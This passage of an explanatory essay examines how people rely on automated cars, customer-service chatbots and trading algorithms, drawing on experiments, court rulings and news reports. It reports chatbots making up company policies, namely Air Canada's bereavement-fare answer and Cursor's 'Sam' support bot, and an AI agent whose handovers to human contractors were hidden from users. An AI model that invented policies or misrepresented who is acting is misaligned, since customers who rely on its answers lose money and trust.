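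Soni and colleagues found that participants changed their behaviour only when the Prius was behind them or approaching, so that its driver would have to react. When participants followed the Prius, they kept about the same distance as from a human-driven car. This makes sense if expectations affect reliance, because a driver following another car relies mainly on their own brakes. Other studies did find changes in following distance. In a Chinese field test with ten drivers that Reddy describes, those who believed in automated cars followed them more closely and sceptics followed at a greater distance, but only when they could tell that the car was automated.

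Drivers may exploit the caution of automated cars. In a German simulator study cited by Reddy, 17 drivers were told that automated cars avoid collisions, and they then pulled out in front of them more often than in front of human-driven cars. Alhuraish and colleagues found that people on American roads cut in about two metres closer to Waymos than to human-driven cars. In TRL's overtaking task, participants could move out in front of a car coming up in the faster lane. They did so in 9 of 120 drives when the car looked human-driven, 15 of 120 when it was subtly marked as automated, and 21 of 120 when it was clearly marked.

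Those counts were too small for TRL to test, and four of the 60 drivers made 19 of the 45 manoeuvres. One of the four pulled out only in front of automated cars and said that these cars dropped back to let him in. The simulator made human-driven cars slow down in the same way, but he had never pulled out in front of one, so he had no chance to find out.

If a driver cuts in front of an automated car that brakes dependably, that driver saves time, the car's passengers lose some, and whoever is behind it has to brake too. A following driver who did not expect the car to stop for someone cutting in may hit it from behind. Exploiting the car's braking in this way can therefore cause a crash even when the driver who cuts in has judged the car correctly.

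### When the software changes and the car does not

A company whose cars always give way has an incentive to make them give way less often. In 2025, Waymo adopted a driving style it called "confidently assertive". The cars looked the same as before, so other road users had no sign that a new version of the software was driving.

People who had learned to pull out in front of the earlier Waymos might need many encounters with the new version before they could reliably judge whether it would make room. The car may still brake in time to avoid a crash, so the change could make people worse at predicting who will go first without making a collision much more likely.

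Published safety figures don't isolate the change either. Waymo combines the crashes and miles of all its software releases, because smaller groups would give less certain results. But its mileage has grown so fast that most of the miles come from recent versions. IIHS counted about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, which suggests that roughly four-fifths of the 271 million date from 2025 or later. The reduction in injury crashes is similar in the two analyses, at 81% and 82%. Because the analyses use different methods, the comparison is only weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the more assertive cars injure more people.

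No experiment in this group changed a car's driving style during the study without changing its looks. The nearest case is Reddy's mixed group, who met both defensive and assertive automated cars, all painted the same yellow. Their critical gap in front of a yellow car was 6.32 seconds. Three in five of these cars were defensive, and weighting the other two groups' gaps in that proportion gives an average of 6.43 seconds. The mixed group therefore seem to have formed something close to a pooled estimate for all yellow cars. Drivers who meet robotaxis from several companies, or from one company before and after an update, may do the same.

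Other drivers can tell that software is driving a Waymo, since no person drives one in normal service. But many private cars look the same from the next lane whether the person in the front seat is steering or the software is. With partial automation (Level 2 on the industry's scale), the software steers and controls the speed while the person must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the person may look away under certain conditions but must take over when asked.

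Uncertainty about whether a person or software is driving affects braking and giving way differently. Eye contact or a wave may settle who goes first if the person in the other car is driving. If software is driving, other drivers can't tell from that person's gaze what the car will do, and seeing the person read a phone is not necessarily a reason for alarm. A driver who is wrong about which is in control could draw the wrong conclusion even with a clear view of the person inside.

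### The turquoise lamp

One proposed remedy is a lamp that lights up only while the software is driving. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of automation, describes it in its recommended practice J3134. The lamp is turquoise, close to the cyan that Fuest and colleagues used for their light strip. They explain that cyan is easy to see and, unlike red, amber or the blue of emergency vehicles, has no established meaning in traffic.

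Mercedes-Benz has used turquoise lamps on cars with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, and obtained permission for the lamps in California and Nevada in 2023. Lamps suit these cars because control can switch between the system and the driver during a journey. A permanent sticker marking the car as automated would be wrong whenever the driver took over, so Stange and colleagues recommend labels that show the current driving mode. In November 2026, the UN regulation on the lamp was still a draft.

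In Fuest and colleagues' study, 66% of participants preferred automated cars to be marked, even though the marking had not changed how participants drove. Supporters mainly said that it would help them judge what the car was going to do and adjust their own driving. Reddy's experiment provides some support for this, since people who could recognise the yellow cars learned to treat the assertive version differently from ordinary traffic.

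In Fuest and colleagues' study, people who opposed marking automated cars said that such a car should not attract attention, that it was a normal road user, or that other drivers would abuse its caution. German driving instructors, whose cars often carry signs, have experienced the last problem. Of 40 who gave usable answers to an online question, 52.5% preferred to drive without a sign and 27.5% preferred to have one. Some found that other drivers were more considerate towards a marked car, but more reported less consideration and riskier behaviour, such as cutting in too closely. The instructors were volunteers from two Facebook groups, and a learner's car stalls and hesitates in ways that an automated car might not.

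Drivers may also give marked cars more room than necessary. In a Chinese survey of 4,865 people, 64% of drivers said they would change lanes to keep away from an automated car. If that many did, marking them would cause many lane changes, each with some risk, to avoid cars that might be safer than the ones in the next lane. However, people may not drive as they say they would. Only 18% of Fuest and colleagues' participants said they would behave normally around such a car in real traffic, yet in the simulator they drove much the same with and without the marking.

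Avoidance can also slow traffic. When Reddy simulated a junction where 75% of the cars on the main road were assertive and recognisable, accounting for drivers' larger critical gaps increased the delay on the side road by up to 75%. This delay is a drawback of marking the cars unless they really are less likely to give way, in which case drivers are right to wait.

The lamp's main weakness is that it shows only whether a car is driving itself. Cautious and assertive systems would display the same turquoise, as would the same car before and after an update, and drivers would apply what they had learned about one to the other. Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves would also make the signal less reliable.

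The case for the lamp is therefore strongest for private cars that switch between a person and software, because other drivers have few other ways to tell which is driving. The lamp adds less information on robotaxis that people already recognise. Even on a private car, the lamp will improve other drivers' predictions only if the systems that display it brake and give way in similar ways, or if drivers can learn how they differ.

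## Customer service by people and AI agents

A customer who relies on a wrong answer may not find out for weeks, after paying for a flight or missing a deadline. AI systems now answer many customer enquiries. Septianto (2026), in *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service*, reports that the AI platform of Australia's Commonwealth Bank handles more than two million conversations a month, and that self-service AI supported 55% of enquiries to Australia Post in 2025.

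### What a customer relies on

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chat service how long they have to return a kettle. The agent says they have 60 days and promises to email a returns label. If the customer then puts off the return, they are relying on the answer to be correct, or on the company to honour it even if it is wrong, because the agent had authority to speak for the company. They are also relying on the agent to send the label.

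An answer that binds the company does not have to be correct. If it is right with probability r, and the company honours a wrong answer with probability h, the customer gets the refund with probability

r + (1 − r) × h

If an agent is right 90% of the time, a customer can count on 95% of its answers when the company honours half of the wrong ones, but only 90% when it honours none. A customer who overestimates how many wrong answers the company will honour can therefore rely too much on the agent, even after judging its accuracy correctly.

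Customers have learned what to expect from years of dealing with human staff. A clerk who does not know the returns policy will often say so or ask a colleague, so a prompt and specific answer suggests that the clerk knows it. A language model can give an equally prompt and specific answer that has no basis in the policy. Companies usually accept that their employees speak for them, but may not accept that a chatbot does. A clerk who promises to send a return label can do it later, whereas a chatbot can do so only if the company has connected it to a system that sends labels.

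### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes how Jake Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a bereavement fare from Vancouver in November 2022, after a grandmother's death in Ontario. According to the website's chatbot, someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights to Ontario and back for $1,630.36. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

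Moffatt wrongly believed that the chatbot's answer matched the airline's policy, but did not mistake the chatbot for a person. Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and a representative estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed claiming it after the trip, so the call did not correct the mistake.

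Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and later sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

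The tribunal found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, since a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 for the difference in fares.

The company therefore had to honour most of what its chatbot had promised, but not until 15 months after Moffatt booked. The ruling settled who should bear the loss but did not establish how often the chatbot was right, which a customer would need to know to decide whether to spend a few minutes reading the linked page.

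### The policy that Cursor never had

In April 2025, Cursor, an AI coding tool, was logging users out when they switched between computers. One user emailed customer support, and "Sam" replied, describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that there was no such policy and that Sam was an AI. Cursor's cofounder Michael Truell blamed the logouts on a bug in how the software managed sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

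According to *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), the user did not suspect that Sam was an AI. When the user described the problem on Reddit, other customers took Sam's reply as official confirmation that the policy had changed. Some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions before Truell explained that a "front-line AI support bot" had given an incorrect answer.

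A human employee could also have misunderstood the logouts. But employees normally hear about new policies from their employer, so customers can reasonably believe an employee who says there is one. A model's answer doesn't justify the same belief, because the model may have made up the policy to explain the fault. Each customer who read about Sam's email trusted it as if an employee had written it, so one wrong answer misled many people.

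If the email had been signed as coming from an AI, some customers might have asked for confirmation before they cancelled. Many were programmers, who had more reason than most to know that language models make things up. But Moffatt relied on the chatbot despite knowing that no employee was answering, so a label would not have been enough for everyone.

Another Cursor customer, healthcare start-up cofounder Melanie Warrick, told Goldman that support had repeatedly sent the same "canned, likely AI-generated response" without resolving an error. Warrick stopped using the tool. A human employee might have noticed that the first reply had not worked.

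### Staff taken for machines

Customers also mistake human agents for AI. Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI* quotes a June 2025 Bloomberg report, for which workers in four countries described callers who thought they were machines. Jessica Lindsey, who answers calls for American Express from her home office in Oklahoma, said that some callers shout for a representative and then hang up. Another worker, Seth, said that callers asked him about once a week whether he was an AI. One questioned him for about 20 minutes and asked what kind of fishing rod he used.

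These callers had some reason to be suspicious, since many had just dealt with an automated system and then heard Lindsey read from an approved script. Landymore adds in *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI* that Seth's employer threatened to fire workers who departed from the script. Monitoring software in call centres can flag an agent who uses the wrong words or tone of voice. Such rules and monitoring discourage the hesitations and changes of tone that listeners associate with people.

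Some call centres use software that softens workers' accents or filters out background noise as they speak. This can make staff easier to understand, but it may also remove signs that the speaker is a person in a real place. A caller who hears a slight distortion in the processed voice could then think the voice is synthetic. It is not clear how often this happens.

Suppose half the voices on a phone line are AIs and callers recognise 80% of them. In the voice game described earlier, English-language listeners mistook real people for machines 13% of the time. If callers do the same, 14% of the voices they take for AIs will belong to people. If scripts and software lead callers to mistake staff for AIs 40% of the time, that share will rise to a third.

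A caller who hangs up on a person who could have helped is under-relying on that person. Callers may have learned to do this by dealing with automated systems. In a June 2026 survey of 1,001 American adults by Parloa, which sells AI service agents, more than half admitted trying to get around a chatbot. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, reports that 43.9% of those had shouted "human" or "person" on the phone. Shouting may work on an automated menu, but it doesn't help when the agent is already human.

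Lindsey coughs or giggles to show that she is human. Sarah (a pseudonym), who works in fraud prevention, interrupts callers because she has noticed that AIs let people finish. Neither method will work for long if developers give AIs the same habits. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports a field experiment in which adding interjections and filler words to a chatbot's speech made people more likely to respond to its calls. People who listen for an "um" could therefore mistake such a chatbot for a person, or assume that a person reading a script is an AI.

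### Lower sales and better judgement

The best-known experiment on disclosing a service agent's identity predates current language models. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker, offering to renew a loan. Some of the human callers were proficient and others inexperienced. Customers called by the chatbot learned that it was one at the start, after the conversation, after a purchase, or never, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

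When customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, it made as many sales as proficient workers and four times as many as inexperienced ones. Telling them at the start of the call reduced its sales by more than 79.7%, to below the level of inexperienced workers.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were more curt, had shorter conversations, and rated the chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The fall in sales was not simply due to people hanging up. The fall was smaller among customers with previous experience of AI and when disclosure came later, though disclosure after a purchase cannot help customers decide whether to buy.

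Luo and colleagues attribute the fall to prejudice against machines, because they consider the chatbot objectively competent. Their evidence is that it sold as much as skilled salespeople, which does not show whether customers benefited from buying. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the loan renewal as an attractive offer, so some customers may have lost out by refusing it. But the sales figures alone cannot show whether disclosure made customers' trust more or less accurate.

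To see why, consider an invented example in which half of a company's offers are good for the customer, half are bad, and disclosure cuts sales by 80%.

| | Good offers accepted | Bad offers accepted | All offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Disclosure makes customers refuse more of everything | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Disclosure makes customers check the terms | 8% | 0% | 4% |

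The company loses the same number of sales in the last two rows. But in the second row customers are no better at telling good offers from bad, while in the third they accept only good ones. An experiment would have to record how good each offer was, as well as whether the customer accepted it, to tell these outcomes apart.

### Newer trials

Later field experiments found smaller effects of disclosure, though in different settings. In the experiment with filler words, a truck-sharing platform's voice chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers about jobs. When it disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot, drivers were about 11% less likely to respond. A driver who needs work may have more reason to stay on the line than someone who gets an unexpected sales call.

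Adding interjections and filler words raised the probability of a response by over 5.6%, the length of conversations by 24.9% and drivers' stated intention to accept a job by 10.1%. They helped even when the chatbot disclosed its identity. The researchers suggest that drivers trusted it more, but filler words do not make a chatbot's information about a job more accurate. The extra trust would make drivers' trust better calibrated only if they had previously trusted the chatbot too little.

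In text chats, a disclosed AI has sold about as well as human staff. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, an AI sales agent made by the author's company, on 20 websites with staffed live chat between May and September 2026. Visitors were randomly assigned to human staff or to Javo, which introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26% of those with Javo bought something or took a similar step, such as making a booking, compared with 11.20% of those with human staff. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with human staff.

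The trial did not test a version of Javo that hid being an AI, so it cannot show how disclosure affected sales. It also compared only visitors who joined a conversation, which excluded anyone who saw the words "AI shopping assistant" and ignored the chat. The comparison may therefore have missed some sales lost because of disclosure.

Tannenbaum also measured some aspects of Javo's reliability. Its rates of unsupported product claims, returns and complaints stayed within preset limits. The system checked prices, discounts and policy statements against each website's data before showing them to customers, which might have caught the Air Canada error. These measures don't show how much customers trusted Javo.

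Companies that sell human service report less favourable results for AI. Answering Service Care, which provides people to answer calls, analysed over a million calls and reports that callers abandoned about 4% of those answered by people, but up to nearly 25% of those answered by a disclosed AI. The abandonment rate does not show whether callers who hung up were avoiding a poor service or giving up on a good one. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) registered an experiment on whether explaining why a company uses AI keeps more callers on the line, but that outcome has the same limitation.

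Septianto and colleagues found that after a service failure, people felt more relief with a text chatbot than with a voice one, and that greater relief went with better ratings of the service. Typing may give upset customers time to calm down, but they still may not know whether the chatbot's answer is right.

People can take a while to recognise that a caller is an AI when nobody tells them. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a Brisbane radio host who took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who was calling about property sales, was not a person. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) points out that companies now use AI in phone calls and messaging services, where people have historically expected a human.

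### Handing a customer from an AI to a person

Many services start with an AI and pass difficult cases to staff. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) quotes a report that Californians will have a right to a human agent from January 2027, which will probably make handovers more common there. After a handover, customers may assume that the new agent knows what the AI promised and will honour it. They may also carry over trust or distrust from the AI, as Lindsey's callers did when they arrived angry.

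Choi and colleagues studied a Chinese consumer finance company that randomly assigned some overdue debts to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers. People handled all of these debts from the sixth day. By day 5, the share of the overdue amount collected was 12 percentage points lower for the debts assigned to AI. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but hardly narrowed over the next 11 months.

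Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments. A slow start alone may not explain these lasting effects, because repayments largely recovered within days when borrowers first heard from an inexperienced human caller or received a weekend call. The comparison is imperfect, since one weak call by a person may have set repayment back less than five days of AI calls did. The AI dates from around 2021, and a current system might do better.

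In the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI than to a human caller, and those who did promise an AI were less likely to keep their word. A company that relied on its experience with human callers to predict repayments would therefore overestimate how many of the promises made to its AI would be kept.

Customers sometimes do not know about a handover between an AI and a person. In September 2026, Meta announced that its AI agent, Muse, could phone American businesses for users. In *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, Koebler (2026) found that Meta was testing a version that passed some calls to human contractors. One tester learned this only after the call and worried about having shared information that they thought only an AI would use.

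Unlike most of the customers described so far, who expected a person's judgement or authority, this tester expected the privacy of dealing with a machine. Hidden handovers also mislead users about the AI. If a contractor succeeds where the AI would have failed, the user will credit the AI and may rely on it too much next time. Users could also blame the AI for a contractor's behaviour. According to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026), one of the contractors' calls ended with a racist remark.

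### AI agents that call companies

When a customer has an AI call a company, the company's staff, rather than the customer, may not know whether they are talking to a person or an AI. On 17 November 2026, Google announced that its Gemini assistant could call businesses. Rosenberg (2026), in *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up*, reports that Google is introducing the feature for free in six countries, including the United States, Japan and India.

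Staff rely on a caller in much the same ways as customers rely on staff. They need the caller to give correct information and to have authority to act for the customer. They also need the customer to follow through, for example by turning up for an appointment that an AI booked.

The sponsored article *AI Customers Are Here. Is Your Contact Center Ready to Serve Them?* (Scott, 2026) describes a case at a large American bank. A worker took an AI caller through the identity checks and agreed on terms for repaying a debt, and only then asked what to do about the AI caller. The bank had no policy for such calls. When a consultant described the case at an industry event, the audience generally thought they would probably hang up and assume fraud.

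Hanging up on AI callers can make sense if staff cannot check a caller's authority. Suppose 90 of every 100 AI callers act for real customers and 10 are fraudulent. If serving a genuine caller gains the bank £5 and serving a fraudulent one costs it £500, the bank gains on average only when the chance that a caller is genuine is above 500/505, or about 99%. Staff who know only that a caller is an AI should refuse to serve it, because that chance is 90%. But if a check accepts every genuine agent and catches 95% of the fraudulent ones, 90 of every 90.5 callers that pass will be genuine, or 99.4%, which is enough to serve them.

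Security questions about a first pet or a childhood street can show that a caller has a customer's personal details, but an AI could have these without the customer's permission to negotiate. The consultant recommends digital tokens that show what an agent may do on the customer's behalf. A bank could use the same method for a human assistant, because it needs to establish the caller's permission in either case.

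Staff can also draw conclusions about customers who choose to use an AI. *회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다"…채용담당자가 놀란 이유* (Kim, 2026) describes a Korean recruiter who received a call from a job applicant's AI assistant. The assistant introduced itself as an AI and asked to reschedule the interview. The recruiter agreed but felt that the applicant lacked sincerity. Some online readers of the recruiter's account shared this view, while others thought the applicant was using AI well.

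Another reader who received a similar call asked that the applicant call directly, because the matter involved personal information. The AI asked whether the company could confirm the details without that information, and kept repeating the question.

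## Trading against people and algorithms

Someone buying shares on an exchange cannot ask whether the seller is an AI, as a bank clerk can ask a caller, because the exchange shows only prices and quantities. *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, cites an estimate that algorithms accounted for more than 70% of American share trading in 2011. Most of these algorithms follow fixed rules and are far simpler than the language models that answer customers, but other traders still have to predict what they will do.

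### What an order book shows

An exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell each share, called the order book. Here is an invented example.

| Buyers offer | Shares wanted | Sellers ask | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| £9.99 | 300 | £10.01 | 200 |
| £9.98 | 500 | £10.02 | 400 |
| £9.90 | 1,000 | £10.10 | 1,000 |

Each of these offers is a limit order, which stays on the list at a stated price until it is matched or cancelled. A market order trades immediately at the best prices on the list. The spread is the gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, here 2p.

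Suppose one buyer has posted an order for 300 shares at £9.99, another for 500 at £9.98, and others for at least 1,000 at £9.90. Someone who sells 1,000 shares with a market order will fill the first two orders, sell the last 200 shares at £9.90, and get £9,967 in total. If the first two buyers cancel a moment before the sale, all 1,000 shares go at £9.90 and the seller gets £67 less. The seller therefore relies on the buyers not to cancel.

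Traders also rely on prices to carry information. If a share costs £10, most people assume others have researched the company and judged it to be worth about that much. Anyone who plans to sell quickly in a crisis relies on somebody being willing to buy while prices are falling.

Exchanges usually hide who placed each order. If a pension fund selling a million shares had to reveal its name, other traders could guess its plan from the first few orders and sell ahead of it, lowering the price it got. But anonymity also prevents traders from learning which counterparties are dependable, or which are algorithms.

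Some traders mislead others by spoofing, which means placing orders that they intend to cancel. A spoofer who wants to sell might post large offers to buy, wait for others to raise their prices in response, sell to them, and cancel the offers. Wang and Wellman, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated a market where some traders use the order book to predict prices and others ignore it. Spoofing can mislead only the traders who use the book, but those who ignore it also give up the information in genuine orders.

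### Believing that algorithms are present

Laboratory markets can separate the effect of trading algorithms from the effect of believing they are present. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, had groups of six trade an asset that paid a random dividend averaging 24 units in each of 15 rounds. The asset was therefore worth 360 units at the start and 24 less after each round, and participants had a table showing this. Prices in such experiments nevertheless tend to rise far above the asset's value and then crash.

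The researchers told 72 participants that they would trade only with people, and another 72 that an algorithm might be present. Both groups traded only with people. A third group of 72 did have an algorithm in their markets, so the researchers were being honest when they said there might be one. All participants had seen a word cloud of what earlier participants expected of a trading algorithm.

Prices stayed closer to the asset's value when people thought an algorithm might be present. In the statistical model, the odds that this belief reduced mispricing were 20,000 to 1. But the comparison covers only 24 markets, and all the participants were men, most of them students.

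One explanation is that a bubble depends on buyers who expect to resell at a higher price. Suppose an asset is worth 300 units and costs 400, and a buyer hopes to resell it for 420. The buyer gains 20 by reselling it and loses 100 by having to keep it. By the threshold rule, the purchase makes sense only if the chance of reselling is above 100/120, or 83%. A buyer who suspects that one of the other five traders is a program that never overpays may think the chance is lower. Farjam and Kirchkamp also suggest that people may get less excited when trading against a computer, and they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

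No bubbles formed in an experiment by Akiyama and colleagues in which each participant traded with five programs and knew that the programs bought and sold only at the asset's true value.

Other attempts to change only people's beliefs have had less clear results. In eight of their 16 human-only sessions, Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, told participants that an algorithm might be trading. Mispricing was about a quarter lower in those sessions, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few sessions, the result is consistent with either no effect or a moderate one. Participants also got no information about how the algorithm might trade, whereas Farjam and Kirchkamp's participants had the word cloud.

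In *Algorithmic Trading, What if It is Just an Illusion?*, Jacob Leal and Hanaki (2018) told some participants that they might meet a spoofing algorithm, and others that they might meet a market maker, which continuously offers to buy and sell. People who expected an algorithm made first forecasts that were further from the asset's value, predicted more volatile prices and waited longer before placing an order. In their review, Bao and colleagues report that the two descriptions had much the same effect, so people evidently reacted more to the prospect of meeting an algorithm than to whether it would exploit them or make trading easier. Bao and colleagues also conclude that the announcement had no clear effect on prices.

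A trading algorithm may do more harm when people do not know it is there. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Grossklags and Schmidt in which a program exploited inconsistent prices in a prediction market. When participants did not know about the program, prices were further from the true values than in markets without it. Participants who knew about it bid more cautiously, and prices were more accurate. However, as Farjam and Kirchkamp point out, only the informed participants had read anything about trading algorithms, so the information itself may have made them more careful.

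### Algorithms that post orders and algorithms that take them

An algorithm's behavior matters more to other traders than the fact that it is an algorithm. *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023) compared two types of algorithm in 600 short markets with 220 participants. Each market had eight traders, some of whom valued the asset 10 units more than the others did, so moving it to them created a gain. Midway through each market, an announcement revealed whether the asset's basic value was 20 or 80.

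The largest trader was a person, an algorithm that posted limit orders, or an algorithm that only accepted other people's limit orders. In markets with an algorithm, participants knew that the largest trader was a computer but not how it traded.

| | Humans only | Order-taking algorithm | Order-posting algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gains achieved | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Share of trades at efficient prices | 51% | about 65% | about 75% |
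| Change in the other traders' combined payoff | – | −86 units (−2%) | +2 units |

The order-posting algorithm made trading easier and kept nearly all the extra gain, so the human traders were no better or worse off. The order-taking algorithm did not significantly increase the total gain, and it took money from the humans by reacting first to news. For example, if a person had offered to buy at 50 and bad news then cut the asset's value to 20, the algorithm would sell to them at 50 before they could cancel.

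A person who posts an order cannot choose who accepts it. Suppose that a fraction q of those who accept have seen some news first, and that each of them costs the person L. The person earns a margin s on every other trade. Posting orders pays only if

s > qL / (1 − q)

If L is 20p, the margin has to be above 1.05p when 5% of those who accept have seen the news, and above 2.2p when 10% have. Traders who have seen no news pay the wider margin too, because whoever posts the order has to set one price for everyone. This has the same effect as a pooled estimate of reliability.

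In the experiment, the spread did not widen significantly, but people learned not to leave outdated orders in the book, and fewer of them fell victim to the algorithm in later rounds. Knowing from the start that they were facing a computer had not been enough to protect them, because they also had to learn how this particular algorithm behaved.

People who scored low on a test of careful reasoning earned more in the markets with algorithms than in those without, perhaps because more accurate prices made their mistakes less costly. People with negative attitudes towards robots made more mistakes when an algorithm was present and earned less.

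Angerer and colleagues tested algorithms that look for inconsistent prices. Their 344 participants traded two assets, A and B. In each round, B's dividend was 24 units higher than A's, so with five payments left, B should have cost 120 units more than A. When the price difference was wrong, a bot bought the underpriced asset and sold the other.

| | Price inconsistency | Bot's average earnings per market |
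|---|---|---|
| No bot | 0.320 | – |
| Slow order-taking bot | 0.182 | 329 |
| Fast order-taking bot | 0.184 | 993 |
| Order-posting bot | 0.095 | 1,220 |

The fast bot earned three times as much as the slow one without making prices any more consistent, so its speed benefited only its owner. Only the order-posting bot also brought prices closer to the assets' true value. It earned the most, but its gains divided among nine traders come to about 136 units each, or 3% of what each trader started with.

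*Humans in charge of trading robots*, by Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, let participants launch their own robots in an anonymous market where nobody could tell whether they were trading with a person or a robot. Robots took part in between two-thirds and four-fifths of trades. Bubbles were as large as in markets without robots. In the early rounds, spreads were wider and sudden price jumps were more common, although the increase in jumps was statistically significant only where participants paid a penalty if they did not launch a robot. In one session, participants launched 35 robots in the first round, but only about five were running at any moment because people kept stopping and replacing them. Anyone trying to learn how the other traders behaved was therefore observing a group that changed within minutes.

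As many as 40% of the robots only accepted orders that others had posted. Such a robot posts no orders while it waits for a suitable price, so it leaves no trace in the order book until it trades. Asparouhova and colleagues point out that studies of real markets miss robots like these for the same reason.

### Guessing what a language model will do

Traders often have to guess what others will guess. Players face the same problem in a simple game where three people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, they all choose zero. Most people choose higher numbers because they expect others to stop reasoning after a step or two.

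Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a number-choosing game for a £3 prize, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Three students chose zero against people, and 11 chose it against the models. Six of those 11 said the models could reason their way to zero, while four expected them to cooperate by choosing zero and sharing the prize.

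Both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, chose 50. They are now very old, and current models might well choose differently. But the students could not have known what these versions would do, and those who chose zero greatly overestimated them.

The mistake did not make the students lose. If a student chose zero and both models chose 50, two-thirds of the average was 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any other number below 50 would also have won. In a market, the same mistake could be expensive. A trader who bets that an overpriced share will fall, confident that algorithms will detect the overpricing and sell, loses money if the algorithms keep buying.

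Practice may also explain part of the difference between 29 and 23, since everyone played against people first. Without the one session in which this version of the game came first, the gap falls to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a large automated program was rapidly selling E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. Volume rose as prices fell, partly because fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

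The program's design treated heavy trading as a sign that plenty of buyers were available. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the regulators drew the opposite lesson, that high volume does not make a market liquid. (A liquid market is one where people can trade quickly without moving the price much.)

The trouble reached ordinary shares at about 2.45 pm. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that liquidity in some of them "completely evaporated". Market makers were obliged to keep offering to buy and sell, and some did so with "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that they never expected anyone to accept. When the serious offers disappeared, market orders went through at these prices, and some shares traded at a penny or $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

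A person who sends a market order to sell relies on someone offering a price close to the last one. Years of normal trading are weaker evidence that this is safe than they seem. By the rule of thumb described earlier, 1,000 trading days without a failure, or about four years, show only that failures happen on fewer than 0.3% of days, which could still mean one every 16 months. Calm days also provide little evidence of what buyers will do in a panic.

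Misplaced reliance on buyers therefore explains the absurd prices fairly well. A seller who had set a minimum price with a limit order would not have sold for a penny. But these prices affected only a small part of the market. About 2 billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3 pm, and more than 98% of them traded within 10% of their price at 2:40.

It explains much less about why prices fell. The large sale came on a day when traders were already nervous. Two of the regulators' early hypotheses, listed by Compliance Week, don't require anyone to have misjudged another trader. One concerned selling that spread between futures and shares, and the other concerned differences between exchanges, some of which slowed trading in a share while others continued.

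FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports a preliminary finding that many active participants withdrew from the futures market during the flash crash, and that electronic market makers may have made matters worse by withdrawing from shares. But Kirilenko and colleagues compared the day of the crash with the three days before it and found that the most active high-frequency traders in the futures did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Anyone who had counted on these firms to support the market in a crash expected something their normal trading had never involved.

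There is also little sign that people lost money because they mistook algorithms for humans. Human dealers can stop buying too, and traders misjudged how reliable counterparties of either kind would be under stress.

### When many traders act alike

Having many buyers makes a market safer only if they do not all leave together. Suppose ten market makers each stop trading on 1% of days. The chance that all ten are missing on the same day is negligible if they stop independently, but 1% if they all follow the same rule for limiting their losses and so stop together.

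Similar behaviour also makes prices less informative. If N traders make equally good estimates of a share's value, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

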